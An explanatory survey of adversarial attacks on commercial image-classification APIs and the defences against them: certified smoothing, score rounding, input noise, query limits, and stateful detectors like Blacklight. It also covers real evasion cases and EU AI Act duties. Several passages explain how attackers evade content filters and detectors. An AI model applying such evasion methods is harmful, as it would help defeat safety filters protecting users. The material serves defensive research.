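The table gives certified accuracy for a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

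| l2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, classifier unknown | Denoiser, classifier known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Not knowing the classifier lowered certified accuracy by only about two points here. The drop was much larger on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 20% with an unknown classifier and 41% with a known one. Leaving the classifier unchanged also gives lower certified accuracy than retraining it. Cohen's retrained model reached 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet.

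Salman's group then put denoisers in front of the image classification services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and obtained certified predictions without access to the models. A customer can thus get a guarantee without the company's help, but it is weak. At σ = 0.25, 100 queries per picture can certify a radius of at most 0.37, or about a quarter of an 8-bit step per colour value. The guarantee also covers only the customer's own vote, so anyone who sends a picture straight to the API still gets the unprotected model.

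### Diffusion models as denoisers

A better denoiser brings accuracy on noisy copies closer to accuracy on clean pictures. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses public diffusion models as denoisers, without further training. These models can already denoise because they learn to generate pictures by removing Gaussian noise from them.

The only adjustment concerns scale. At each level of noise, a diffusion model expects a picture of the form

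√α · x + √(1 − α) · u,

where α falls as the noise increases. Multiplying the noisy copy x + σu by √α gives this form if σ² = (1 − α)/α. With σ = 1 on the diffusion model's scale, which runs from −1 to 1, α is 0.5 and the picture keeps about 71% of its contrast.

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise gradually over hundreds of steps, but a single step worked better for certification. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already uses all the available information about the original, while later steps add fresh noise and make the denoiser fill in missing detail. If the noise has obscured an animal's face, for instance, the denoiser might fill in the face of the wrong species before the picture reaches the classifier.

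The results on ImageNet, compared with the best earlier figure at each radius, were:

| l2 radius | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoiser | Its clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the diffusion method used extra training data and a classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy before any noise. Part of the gain at small radii probably comes from that classifier. At large radii, a smaller sample may have lowered the method's results, since it used 10,000 copies per picture and Cohen's group used 100,000. To certify a radius of 3 at σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, at most 3 of 10,000 copies may disagree, compared with about 100 of 100,000.

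The method is slow on large images. Denoising and classifying one ImageNet image took 1.5 seconds on an A100 GPU, so a vote over 100 noisy copies would take two and a half minutes. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of GPU handled 825 copies a second.

Work from 2025 mostly refines this design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces a remaining weakness to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise, which make the cleaned images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. It therefore trains the classifier against such errors and claims the best certified accuracy so far against l2 perturbations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Because the method requires retraining the classifier, a customer of someone else's API can't use it.

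*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) returns to denoising in many steps and adapts each step to the image. It treats every step as a differentially private mechanism, one whose random output reveals only a limited amount about its input. Adding up those limits bounds how much a perturbation can affect the final answer. The paper reports higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet under one way of guiding the steps.

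Using a single σ for every picture is another limitation, since some pictures tolerate much more noise than others. Choosing σ separately for each picture doesn't by itself preserve the guarantee, because Cohen's proof uses the same σ at x and at x + δ, and an attacker who changes the picture might also change the σ chosen for it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses the single-σ limitation, and it too builds its base classifiers with diffusion denoisers.

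### Following bounds through the network

Someone with the model's parameters can get a certificate without adding noise. Bound propagation starts with the range each input can take within the perturbation budget and computes, layer by layer, the range each number in the network can reach. If the lowest possible score for "panda" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted perturbation can change the answer.

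Suppose a tiny network receives two colour values, a and b, each 0.5 and able to change by up to 0.1 in either direction. Its first layer computes a + b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a − b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The next layer subtracts the second number from the first. Bound propagation uses only the two ranges, so it puts the result between 0.6 and 1.4. But the result equals 2b, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The computed range is twice as wide as the true one because the method treats the two numbers as independent, although both depend on a. If "panda" requires a score above 0.7, the method fails to certify that answer even though no allowed change to the inputs can alter it.

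This excess can build up from layer to layer. More precise versions reduce it but need more computation. Exact methods avoid it, but by 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Researchers usually train a network so that its bounds stay narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

RobustBench lists one such model, a five-layer network from 2020. On CIFAR-10 it has 44.73% clean accuracy and is provably robust on 32.24% of the test images at an l∞ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is at most 0.4 points above the proven figure. The CIFAR-10 record holder from the last section is more than twice as accurate, both on clean images and under attack, but has no proof of robustness.

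Smoothing is at a disadvantage on this l∞ test because it certifies an l2 ball, which needs a radius of 1.74 to contain every l∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. In Carlini's comparison, the best certified accuracy had already fallen to 39.8% at a radius of 1.0, which covers only 4.6/255. On l2 tests the ranking reverses. Cohen's group used the same small network as a leading bound-based method and certified more images at all but the smallest radii.

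### What lies outside a certificate

An l2 certificate gives little information about robustness within the l∞ budgets used in most of this field's tests. On a photograph with 150,528 values, the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 6.1. The largest σ Cohen used was 1, which gives a certified radius of 3.81 when all 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the same label. No photograph in that experiment could therefore have been certified for the whole l∞ budget. Some might still have been robust, since a certificate doesn't show that an error exists beyond its radius.

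The guarantee also doesn't cover camera movements. If a photograph 224 pixels high has a vertical edge between black and white running its full height, shifting the scene sideways by one pixel can turn 224 pixels from black to white. This changes 672 colour values, an l2 distance of 25.9, which is 22 times the radius in the panda example. Rotations move many edges at once. Text edits aren't covered either, because swapping a word for a synonym is not a small step in a space where one can add Gaussian noise.

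A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If the model labels 99% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a gibbon, the wrong label gets the same radius of 1.16. Certified accuracy excludes such errors by checking answers against the test set's labels, but a customer's pictures have no labels to check against. Even when the answer is correct, the certified radius can be too large. The handwritten 7 and 9 from the first section are 3.21 apart in l2, so a certificate of radius 3.5 around the 7 would guarantee that the model classifies the 9 as a 7.

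## Defences in the API itself

A company can change the service around its model instead of the model itself. It can return less information, add noise, clean the pictures it receives, limit each customer's queries, or search those queries for signs of an attack. These measures are all cheaper than retraining, but most leave the decision boundary where it was, so the adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find.

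### Fewer scores and rounded scores

Withholding confidence scores hinders attacks that estimate gradients. In the 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, it raised the median number of queries needed for a targeted attack from 11,550 to 2.7 million. But some newer label-only attacks need only about 20 queries, and adversarial examples made on another model and transferred need no scores. Withholding scores also makes the API less useful to honest customers. For example, a moderation team that receives only labels can't send every picture scoring between 0.4 and 0.7 to a human reviewer.

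Rounding scores to two decimals is a milder defence, since few customers would miss the third. A change of 0.001 in the true score then alters the returned value only about one time in ten, when the score lies next to a rounding boundary. Any class below 0.5% comes back as 0.00, so a targeted attack whose target class starts below that level cannot tell whether small changes to the input raise its score. But a change of 0.01 in the true score always alters the returned value, and an attack that alters many pixels at once can produce changes of that size.

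### Noise in the scores

Suppose that two versions of a picture have true scores 0.001 apart, and that the API adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score it returns. The difference between two returned scores then carries noise of √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. One pair of queries gives the right sign only 53% of the time. Averaging n pairs divides the noise by √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

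0.001 · √n / (√2 · 0.01),

which reaches one at n = 2 × (0.01/0.001)² = 200 pairs. At that point the attacker has the right sign 84% of the time, and after 800 pairs 98%.

Gradient estimation already averages over many directions, so an attacker doesn't have to repeat the same pair. If the typical difference within a pair is 0.001, this noise multiplies the expected squared error of the NES estimate by about 201, and the attacker needs about 201 times as many pairs to compensate. The median attack with full scores would then take about 2.3 million queries, close to the 2.7 million of the label-only attack. Adding more noise would help the company little, since the attacker could ignore the scores and use the labels.

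*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) states that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim, because the number of queries an attack needs grows with the square of the noise but falls with the square of the score difference, and a difference of 0.01 needs only two pairs of queries. These defences also leave the model's errors unchanged.

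The noise causes errors for customers who set their own thresholds. With a threshold of 0.70, a picture whose true score is 0.71 falls below it 16% of the time. If the company chooses the label before adding the noise, the noise doesn't affect customers who read only the label, but it doesn't affect label-only attacks either.

### Noise in the inputs

Adding noise to the picture before the model runs affects label-only attacks too, because labels close to the decision boundary become random. It also disturbs gradient estimates. If the service adds noise of standard deviation s to each colour value and the attacker's step is σ, the squared error of the NES estimate grows by a factor of roughly

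1 + s²/(2σ²),

however steep the model's gradient is. Noise as large as the step means half as many queries again, and noise ten times as large means 51 times as many. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, cite a defence of this type, by Byun and colleagues, as neutralising many black-box adversarial examples with minor Gaussian noise.

An adversarial example that lies well past the decision boundary should usually still fool the model despite random noise, because random changes largely cancel out and barely undo a deliberately chosen perturbation. The noise therefore does little to stop transfer attacks. Customers may also get different answers for the same image, and heavier noise lowers accuracy.

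### Cleaning the picture

JPEG compression turns each 8-by-8 block of pixels into a set of frequencies and rounds the strength of each one, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. If an attack raises a strength from 80 to 86, a rounding step of 40 returns it to 80. If the attack raises it to 101, rounding takes it to 120, nearly doubling the change. Filters work on the pixels directly and smooth away isolated values. Learned purifiers, such as PixelDefend, use a generative model to make the picture more typical. Defense-GAN does this by substituting the closest picture its generator can produce.

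The early claims for these methods failed because of how researchers tested them. A common test made adversarial examples against the bare classifier and then cleaned them, which shows only that the filter works against an attacker who didn't account for it. When Athalye's group attacked the filter and the classifier together, most of the claimed accuracy disappeared. Gradient masking had also made the purifiers look more robust than they were. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) includes PixelDefend and Defense-GAN in a long list of defences, nearly all of which were broken by later attacks.

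An attacker who queries an API adapts to its cleaning filter without knowing about it, because every answer comes from the filter and the model together. Cleaning therefore mainly hinders transferred examples, and even then, more than half of the IAU-FOA attacks still worked after the best of six cleaning methods. The denoisers in the last section differ because a proof covers the vote as a whole.

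Honest users pay in lost detail, which is probably why noise removal worsened ResNet-50's overall score on damaged images.

### How stealthy attacks are in practice

Panebianco and colleagues tested whether black-box adversarial examples survive compression, evade an automatic detector and look normal to people. They ran four score-based attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE. Each attack was meant to make a ResNet label photographs of cats as dogs. SimBA-DCT is a version of SimBA that changes frequencies instead of pixels.

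| Attack | Lost under 0.05 confidence after JPEG | Lost under 0.3 | Detector's AUC | Rated unaltered or slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 89.3% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 4.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 4.7% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 26.7% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The last column comes from a survey of 127 people, most of whom were probably under 30.

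Square Attack, which did well on query counts, is easy for both machines and people to detect. SimBA-DCT is the hardest for people to see but rarely survives compression. ECLIPSE has the best balance, though the paper's conclusion overstates its success by reporting that 89% of its pictures stayed adversarial after compression. That figure is the share of pictures that lost less than 0.3 in confidence. ECLIPSE stops once the confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so a loss of 0.29 could leave "dog" near 0.21, quite possibly behind "cat". By the paper's stricter measure, fewer than one in five survived.

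The compression and detector tests used an l∞ budget of 0.1 and the survey used 0.05, so the columns describe different images. The detector also checked each image separately. ECLIPSE took a median of 8,125 queries, nearly all of them variants of one photograph, so a service that compared queries with each other would have detected the attack much more easily.

### Query limits and flagged queries

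*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that Google's Cloud Vision API then allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. At that rate, an attack that needs 11,550 queries takes six and a half minutes, and one that needs 2.7 million takes 25 hours. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would increase these times to 12 days and more than seven years, unless the attacker opened more accounts. It would not stop an attack that needs 20 queries, or a transferred example that needs one. It would also shut out any customer with a large archive to sort.

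A plain limit treats all queries alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this misses the main cost of attacking a content filter. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph attracts no attention, while someone whose upload the filter recognises as forbidden may lose the account. They call a query flagged if the model puts it in the forbidden class, and propose to measure an attack by

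cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the price of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one.

They then counted both kinds of query on an ImageNet classifier, treating each picture's original class as forbidden content. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of 10 in l2 or 8/255 in l∞.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
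|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, l2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| HopSkipJump, l2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump, l∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS, l∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

About half of HopSkipJump's queries land on the forbidden side of the boundary because the attack tests random steps from a point on it. At $0.0015 per query, Google's price in 2019, the RayS attack costs about $0.49. If each flagged query also costs the attacker a $1 account, the total is about $244.

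Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of adult images. The attack needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, which is four times the usual size and plainly noticeable. They think the service was harder to fool because it accepts only 8-bit images, which prevents the very fine steps that laboratory attacks rely on.

Attacks designed to avoid flagged queries can reduce their number several-fold, often by sending many more ordinary ones. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that ordinary queries also cost money, since some of these attacks send millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. At the 2019 price, each million would cost $1,500. Reporting both counts, as Debenedetti's group recommends, lets readers calculate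 the cost at their own prices.

Under the proposal, a provider would limit the number of flagged uploads instead of all uploads. Suppose a social network suspends accounts after 20 flagged uploads. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures would flag about ten of an honest user's 1,000 uploads, which means few honest users would reach the limit. The RayS attack would reach it after about 27 queries. The rule suits the platform that receives the uploads, but not a company that sells the filter as an API, because its honest customers routinely send forbidden pictures to have them identified.

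### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Query-based attacks send many slightly different versions of one picture, which few honest users do. Chen and colleagues built a detector that uses this difference. It keeps a history of each account's queries and passes every picture through a similarity encoder, a network trained to give similar pictures similar lists of 256 numbers, even after a small shift or rotation. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest queries in the account's history and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account.

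They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures would cause a false alarm. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, an honest customer who sent 1,000 varied pictures would have a 63% chance of at least one. Closing accounts on the first alarm would therefore be harsh, and the researchers concede that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

The detector clears its history after each detection and needs 50 images before it can raise another, so it can raise at most one detection per 51 queries. Two unmodified attacks came very close to that rate. A label-only NES attack took 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 detections per adversarial example, and Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and caused 288. Both attacks always succeeded if the attacker could keep opening accounts. The most effective adaptive attack that Chen's group devised still caused 97 detections.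 Some recent attacks finish within 50 queries and so cause none.

Blacklight compares queries across all accounts, so a new account doesn't give the attacker a fresh start. It works as follows for a CIFAR-10 picture:

1. Reduce every colour value to a coarse scale with steps of 50, which removes most small changes.
2. Write the 3,072 values in one row and turn every run of 20 neighbours into a hash, a code that looks random and can't easily be reversed. A secret number goes into each hash, so outsiders can't compute it themselves. This gives 3,053 codes.
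3. Keep the 50 largest codes as the picture's fingerprint.
4. Look for an earlier fingerprint that shares more than 25 codes with the new one. If there is one, reject the query.

Moving a single value to another step of the coarse scale changes at most 20 of the 3,053 codes, which on average affects a third of one code in the fingerprint. The service stores codes rather than pictures, which is also better for customers' privacy.

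Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It detected every attack before it finished, after 2 to 48 queries on average, and recognised between 61.6% and 100% of the individual attack queries. When it rejected those queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 tries. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. Rejecting queries is milder than closing accounts, because a customer who triggers a false alarm loses only one answer.

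Li's group also removed queries from recorded attacks to imitate more efficient ones. Blacklight detected 89% to 100% of attacks with 50 queries, depending on the type of attack, but only 31% to 100% of those with ten. Lee and colleagues report that adaptive attacks defeated several such detectors in later tests, including Blacklight.

### Near-duplicates from honest users

Some honest customers do send near-duplicates. A security camera produces almost the same frame all night, and a shop may photograph hundreds of products against one white background. Blacklight can't distinguish two such pictures from two attack queries that share as many codes. Li's formula, which closely matched the measured rates, gives the chance that Blacklight flags a pair:

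| Share of all codes in common | Threshold of 25 | Threshold of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 44% | 99.7% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 43% |

Lowering the threshold catches attacks whose queries lie further apart, but it also rejects more legitimate near-duplicates. When Li's group allowed perturbations of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold from 25 to 15 raised the share of Boundary attacks caught from 40% to 95%. It also raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74%, or 7,400 rejections per million legitimate queries. That rate comes from varied benchmark images, and a customer with a fixed camera would see a much higher one.

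Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, set out to prove that no such detector escapes the trade-off. For a detector that flags any two queries whose features are close enough, their bound amounts to

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ K · M / (1 − false-alarm rate) ),

where δ is the attacker's random change to a picture, M is the average distance between honest pictures, and K, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the features reflect distance. Attack queries usually lie much closer together than unrelated photographs do, so the right-hand side is close to one even without false alarms. The theorem therefore permits a nearly perfect detector in the usual case. The measurements are better evidence. With up to a million pictures, Blacklight and another detector, PIHA, gained detections only by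 accepting more false alarms, at every threshold that Hooda and colleagues tried.

Lee and colleagues add a second check to separate cameras from attackers. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack follow a pattern over time. They argue that the scores of honest frames do not. They report a detection rate of 1.00 and a false-alarm rate of at most 0.06, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for an existing detector. The assumption about honest frames is doubtful for video in which the scene changes gradually, since each score would then resemble the one before. A false-alarm rate of 0.06 is also high when attacks are rare. If one sequence of queries in 1,000 is an attack, the system would raise about 60 false alarms for each real one.

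### Attacks that need one query

All these detectors need at least two similar queries. A transferred adversarial example may need only one query, because the attacker searches for it on the substitute model. The API's query history then contains nothing similar.

Chen et al. and Li et al. both acknowledge this gap and propose to fill it with ensemble adversarial training, which still requires retraining the model, using adversarial examples made on several other networks. In Chen's CIFAR-10 test, single-step examples from another network fooled the ordinary model 73.8% of the time and the retrained one 14.4%, about the same as the retrained model's error rate on clean pictures. But retraining had raised that clean error rate from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest users got nearly twice as many wrong answers.

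In 2020, Li's group wrote that attacks from substitute models had low success rates. That is hard to maintain now that IAU-FOA has averaged 75% against commercial models in 2026, though with a large perturbation budget of 16/255. Detection catches some attackers whose first attempt fails, because refining the same picture through the API produces near-duplicate queries. Attackers can avoid sending near-duplicates by trying a different photograph instead.

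## Recorded attacks and legal duties

Attacks that need only one query leave few traces, so evidence of how often small-perturbation attacks happen outside research is limited and mostly indirect.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

The most detailed evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) report it in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Before turning to the company, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports about AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

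In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It was uncertain about 9,174 that imitated the 40 most targeted websites, and sent them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these before they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were simply unlike the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo. The 100 pages used the following methods, some of them more than one:

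| Method | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these changes are easy to see, and a missing or blurred logo would exceed any usual limit on pixel changes. They still count as evasion because the page remains a phishing page. Phishers have used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose such methods because they take little effort and work well enough.

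A 2021 competition also suggests that expertise can replace optimisation. Contestants edited the code of ten phishing pages so that each looked the same on screen but evaded seven detectors, which returned a phishing probability for every query. Four teams evaded every detector with every page. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors' models, but this takes many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They needed 320 queries. They finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did. A contestant working alone took third place with 608 queries and finished on day 12. Query counts leave out this human time, which may be most of the effort in an attack.

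### Attacks that nobody notices

The phishing data includes only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A strong adversarial example can make the detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless, and such a page would never have reached an analyst. The sample is also small, at 100 pages. Even if none of them used an optimised perturbation, the true share among similar pages could be as high as 3%.

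Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a page how its maker produced it. In slides for a 2023 talk, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

An attacker can find a small perturbation without gradients, for example with Square Attack or RayS. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the same point about malware. An attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the best one, which is much the same strategy as a gradient-based attack.

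*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats a claim from Apruzzese's group that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds no independent support for that claim. It also argues that these attacks are impractical because outsiders can't query an intrusion detector. This argument doesn't apply to public APIs, which outsiders can query.

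### Cases in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) has 33 case studies, which include both exercises and crimes. It also grades each attack technique as feasible (it worked in research), demonstrated (it worked in an exercise on a realistic system) or realized (a threat actor used it in a real incident).

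In a case that closely follows the substitute-model attacks described earlier, researchers at Berkeley queried public translation services and trained a copy on the translations. According to the vulnerability database AVID, adversarial inputs developed on the copy made Google Translate and Systran change targeted words, produce vulgar output and drop sentences. PromptRiskDB's *Attack on Machine Translation Services*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an exercise. A small edit to a sensible sentence can cause a targeted word change, but an input that triggers vulgar output is an adversarial example in the sense used here only if it closely resembles a harmless original.

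In a second case, a red team (security staff who imitate attackers) evaded a model at Microsoft. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes how the team used the model and its data to prepare adversarial examples offline, then submitted them through an exposed API. Robustness research studies this kind of optimised input, but without a stated budget (a limit on the size of the changes), we can't tell how small the changes were. The team also knew far more than an ordinary customer would.

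Criminals carried out the third attack. MITRE attributes losses of more than $77 million to "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system" at a foreign tax authority. According to *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025), the attackers stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would, and submitted invoices under the stolen identities. They created a false video instead of slightly altering a genuine one, so a model with perfect robust accuracy might have accepted it too.

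Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and found that many involved no malicious attacker. In two of these, outsiders evaded a spam filter and an antivirus product, then told the companies. The antivirus attack inserted text from the product's list of trusted files into malicious ones. Spammers were using a similar method by 2004, adding harmless words to their messages.

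More recent malicious attacks have often had other targets. *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk by Liaghati (September 2025), included attacks on the systems that host AI models and zero-click attacks (those that need no action from the user) on generative AI tools. Neither description implies a small perturbation of a model's input.

### What practitioners report

Surveys cover companies' concerns more than the attacks they have faced. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, which both Raff's and Apruzzese's groups cite, most participants didn't know how to respond to adversarial attacks and worried mainly about tampering with training data. Only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In interviews published in 2022, a third of developers said they felt insecure about such attacks. When another study that year asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, they generally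 replied, "Why do so?" A company that doesn't look for adversarial examples is unlikely to report any, so these answers are poor evidence that attacks are rare.

Researchers also study different systems from the ones companies use. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% of the papers included tests on images, 5% covered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% included experiments on real systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that researchers often test a model alone, although companies use it as part of a larger system.

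Facebook's spam defences, for example, include layers that look for automated behaviour, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judges the content of a post. Someone who sends thousands of altered pictures may lose their account first, and usually can't tell which layer was responsible. A company that sells classifications through an API has less reason to treat automated queries as suspicious, because most of its honest customers use software to send them.

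Raff's group argues that most companies don't need robust models. They count all errors as equally harmful, as the break-even calculation in the section on adversarial training does, but they also assume that a robust model is as accurate under attack as without it. Even with this assumption in favor of robust models, if an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of queries are attacks, robust training is justified only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 points. The average CIFAR-10 loss of 7.6 points reported earlier would be justified only if at least about 8% of queries were attacks. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models others build into their own products, where one successful attack can do much more harm. They also expect adversarial attacks to become more attractive as companies fix easier weaknesses.

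Part of this argument is already out of date. Raff's group cites tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, but IAU-FOA has since done much better against commercial models, although with a large perturbation budget. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said in 2022 that the main cost of an attack was building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable pattern, rather than the optimisation. Language models that write attack code could reduce that cost, so the small number of recorded attacks is weak evidence that attacks will stay rare over the next few years.

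### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it also requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", including adversarial examples and model evasion.

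The EU has postponed the duty for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

A general image-labelling API is not high-risk just because someone can fool it. If a customer builds a recruitment system on such an API, the duty falls on the customer as the provider of that system. The customer can't retrain the hidden model, so they would have to rely on the API company's cooperation or on protections placed around the model.

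The EU AI Act and the research literature use "robustness" differently. The European Commission's non-binding *Article 15* summary separates resilience to errors and faults from cybersecurity, and places adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A company could therefore show good results on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted images, without addressing the attacks that the Act names. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the legal terms with those of machine learning research and finds shortcomings in the provisions. The requirement for an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity is difficult to apply in practice, partly because it specifies no norm, perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy.

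Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, classed under the Act as having systemic risk, to conduct and document adversarial testing. This testing is broader than measuring robust accuracy. It can include attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, and a provider might do a lot of it without testing any small perturbations.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) updates the taxonomy of attacks and mitigations from NIST, the American standards agency, and offers a common vocabulary for them. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the kind of machine learning, the stage of a model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, according to the *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) entry in the OECD's policy database. Under this taxonomy, a typical attack from the earlier sections happens after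 deployment, is meant to produce a wrong answer, relies on the ability to send queries, and requires no knowledge of the model's parameters.

NIST calls this class of attack evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, which corrupts a model's training. SecurityWeek reported that the previous edition listed evasion among four main types of attack and warned that no foolproof protection existed. The earlier results for adversarial training and randomized smoothing support that warning.

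### Unfinished European standards

Standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general wording into requirements a company can check. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers. Three draft standards are the most relevant here.

| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems, including adversarial examples | Draft of May 2026, open for comment until 15 July 2026 |
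| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft, with a German edition dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Under development |

The first draft bears most directly on adversarial examples. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN describes it as providing "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal. These criteria could include a minimum robust accuracy, or they could cover only a company's procedures. The second draft's scope is less certain. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry has accuracy and robustness in the title but describes a document about transparency, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the same document number under "Transparency". The Luxembourg list shows all three drafts as unfinished.

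The wait for a standard could be shorter than usual. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it receives a positive response during the comment period. Comments from that period then go into the next version, so the first published standard could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out. Until a standard sets a norm, a budget and a minimum attack strength, two providers can both claim an appropriate level of protection after tests of very different difficulty.
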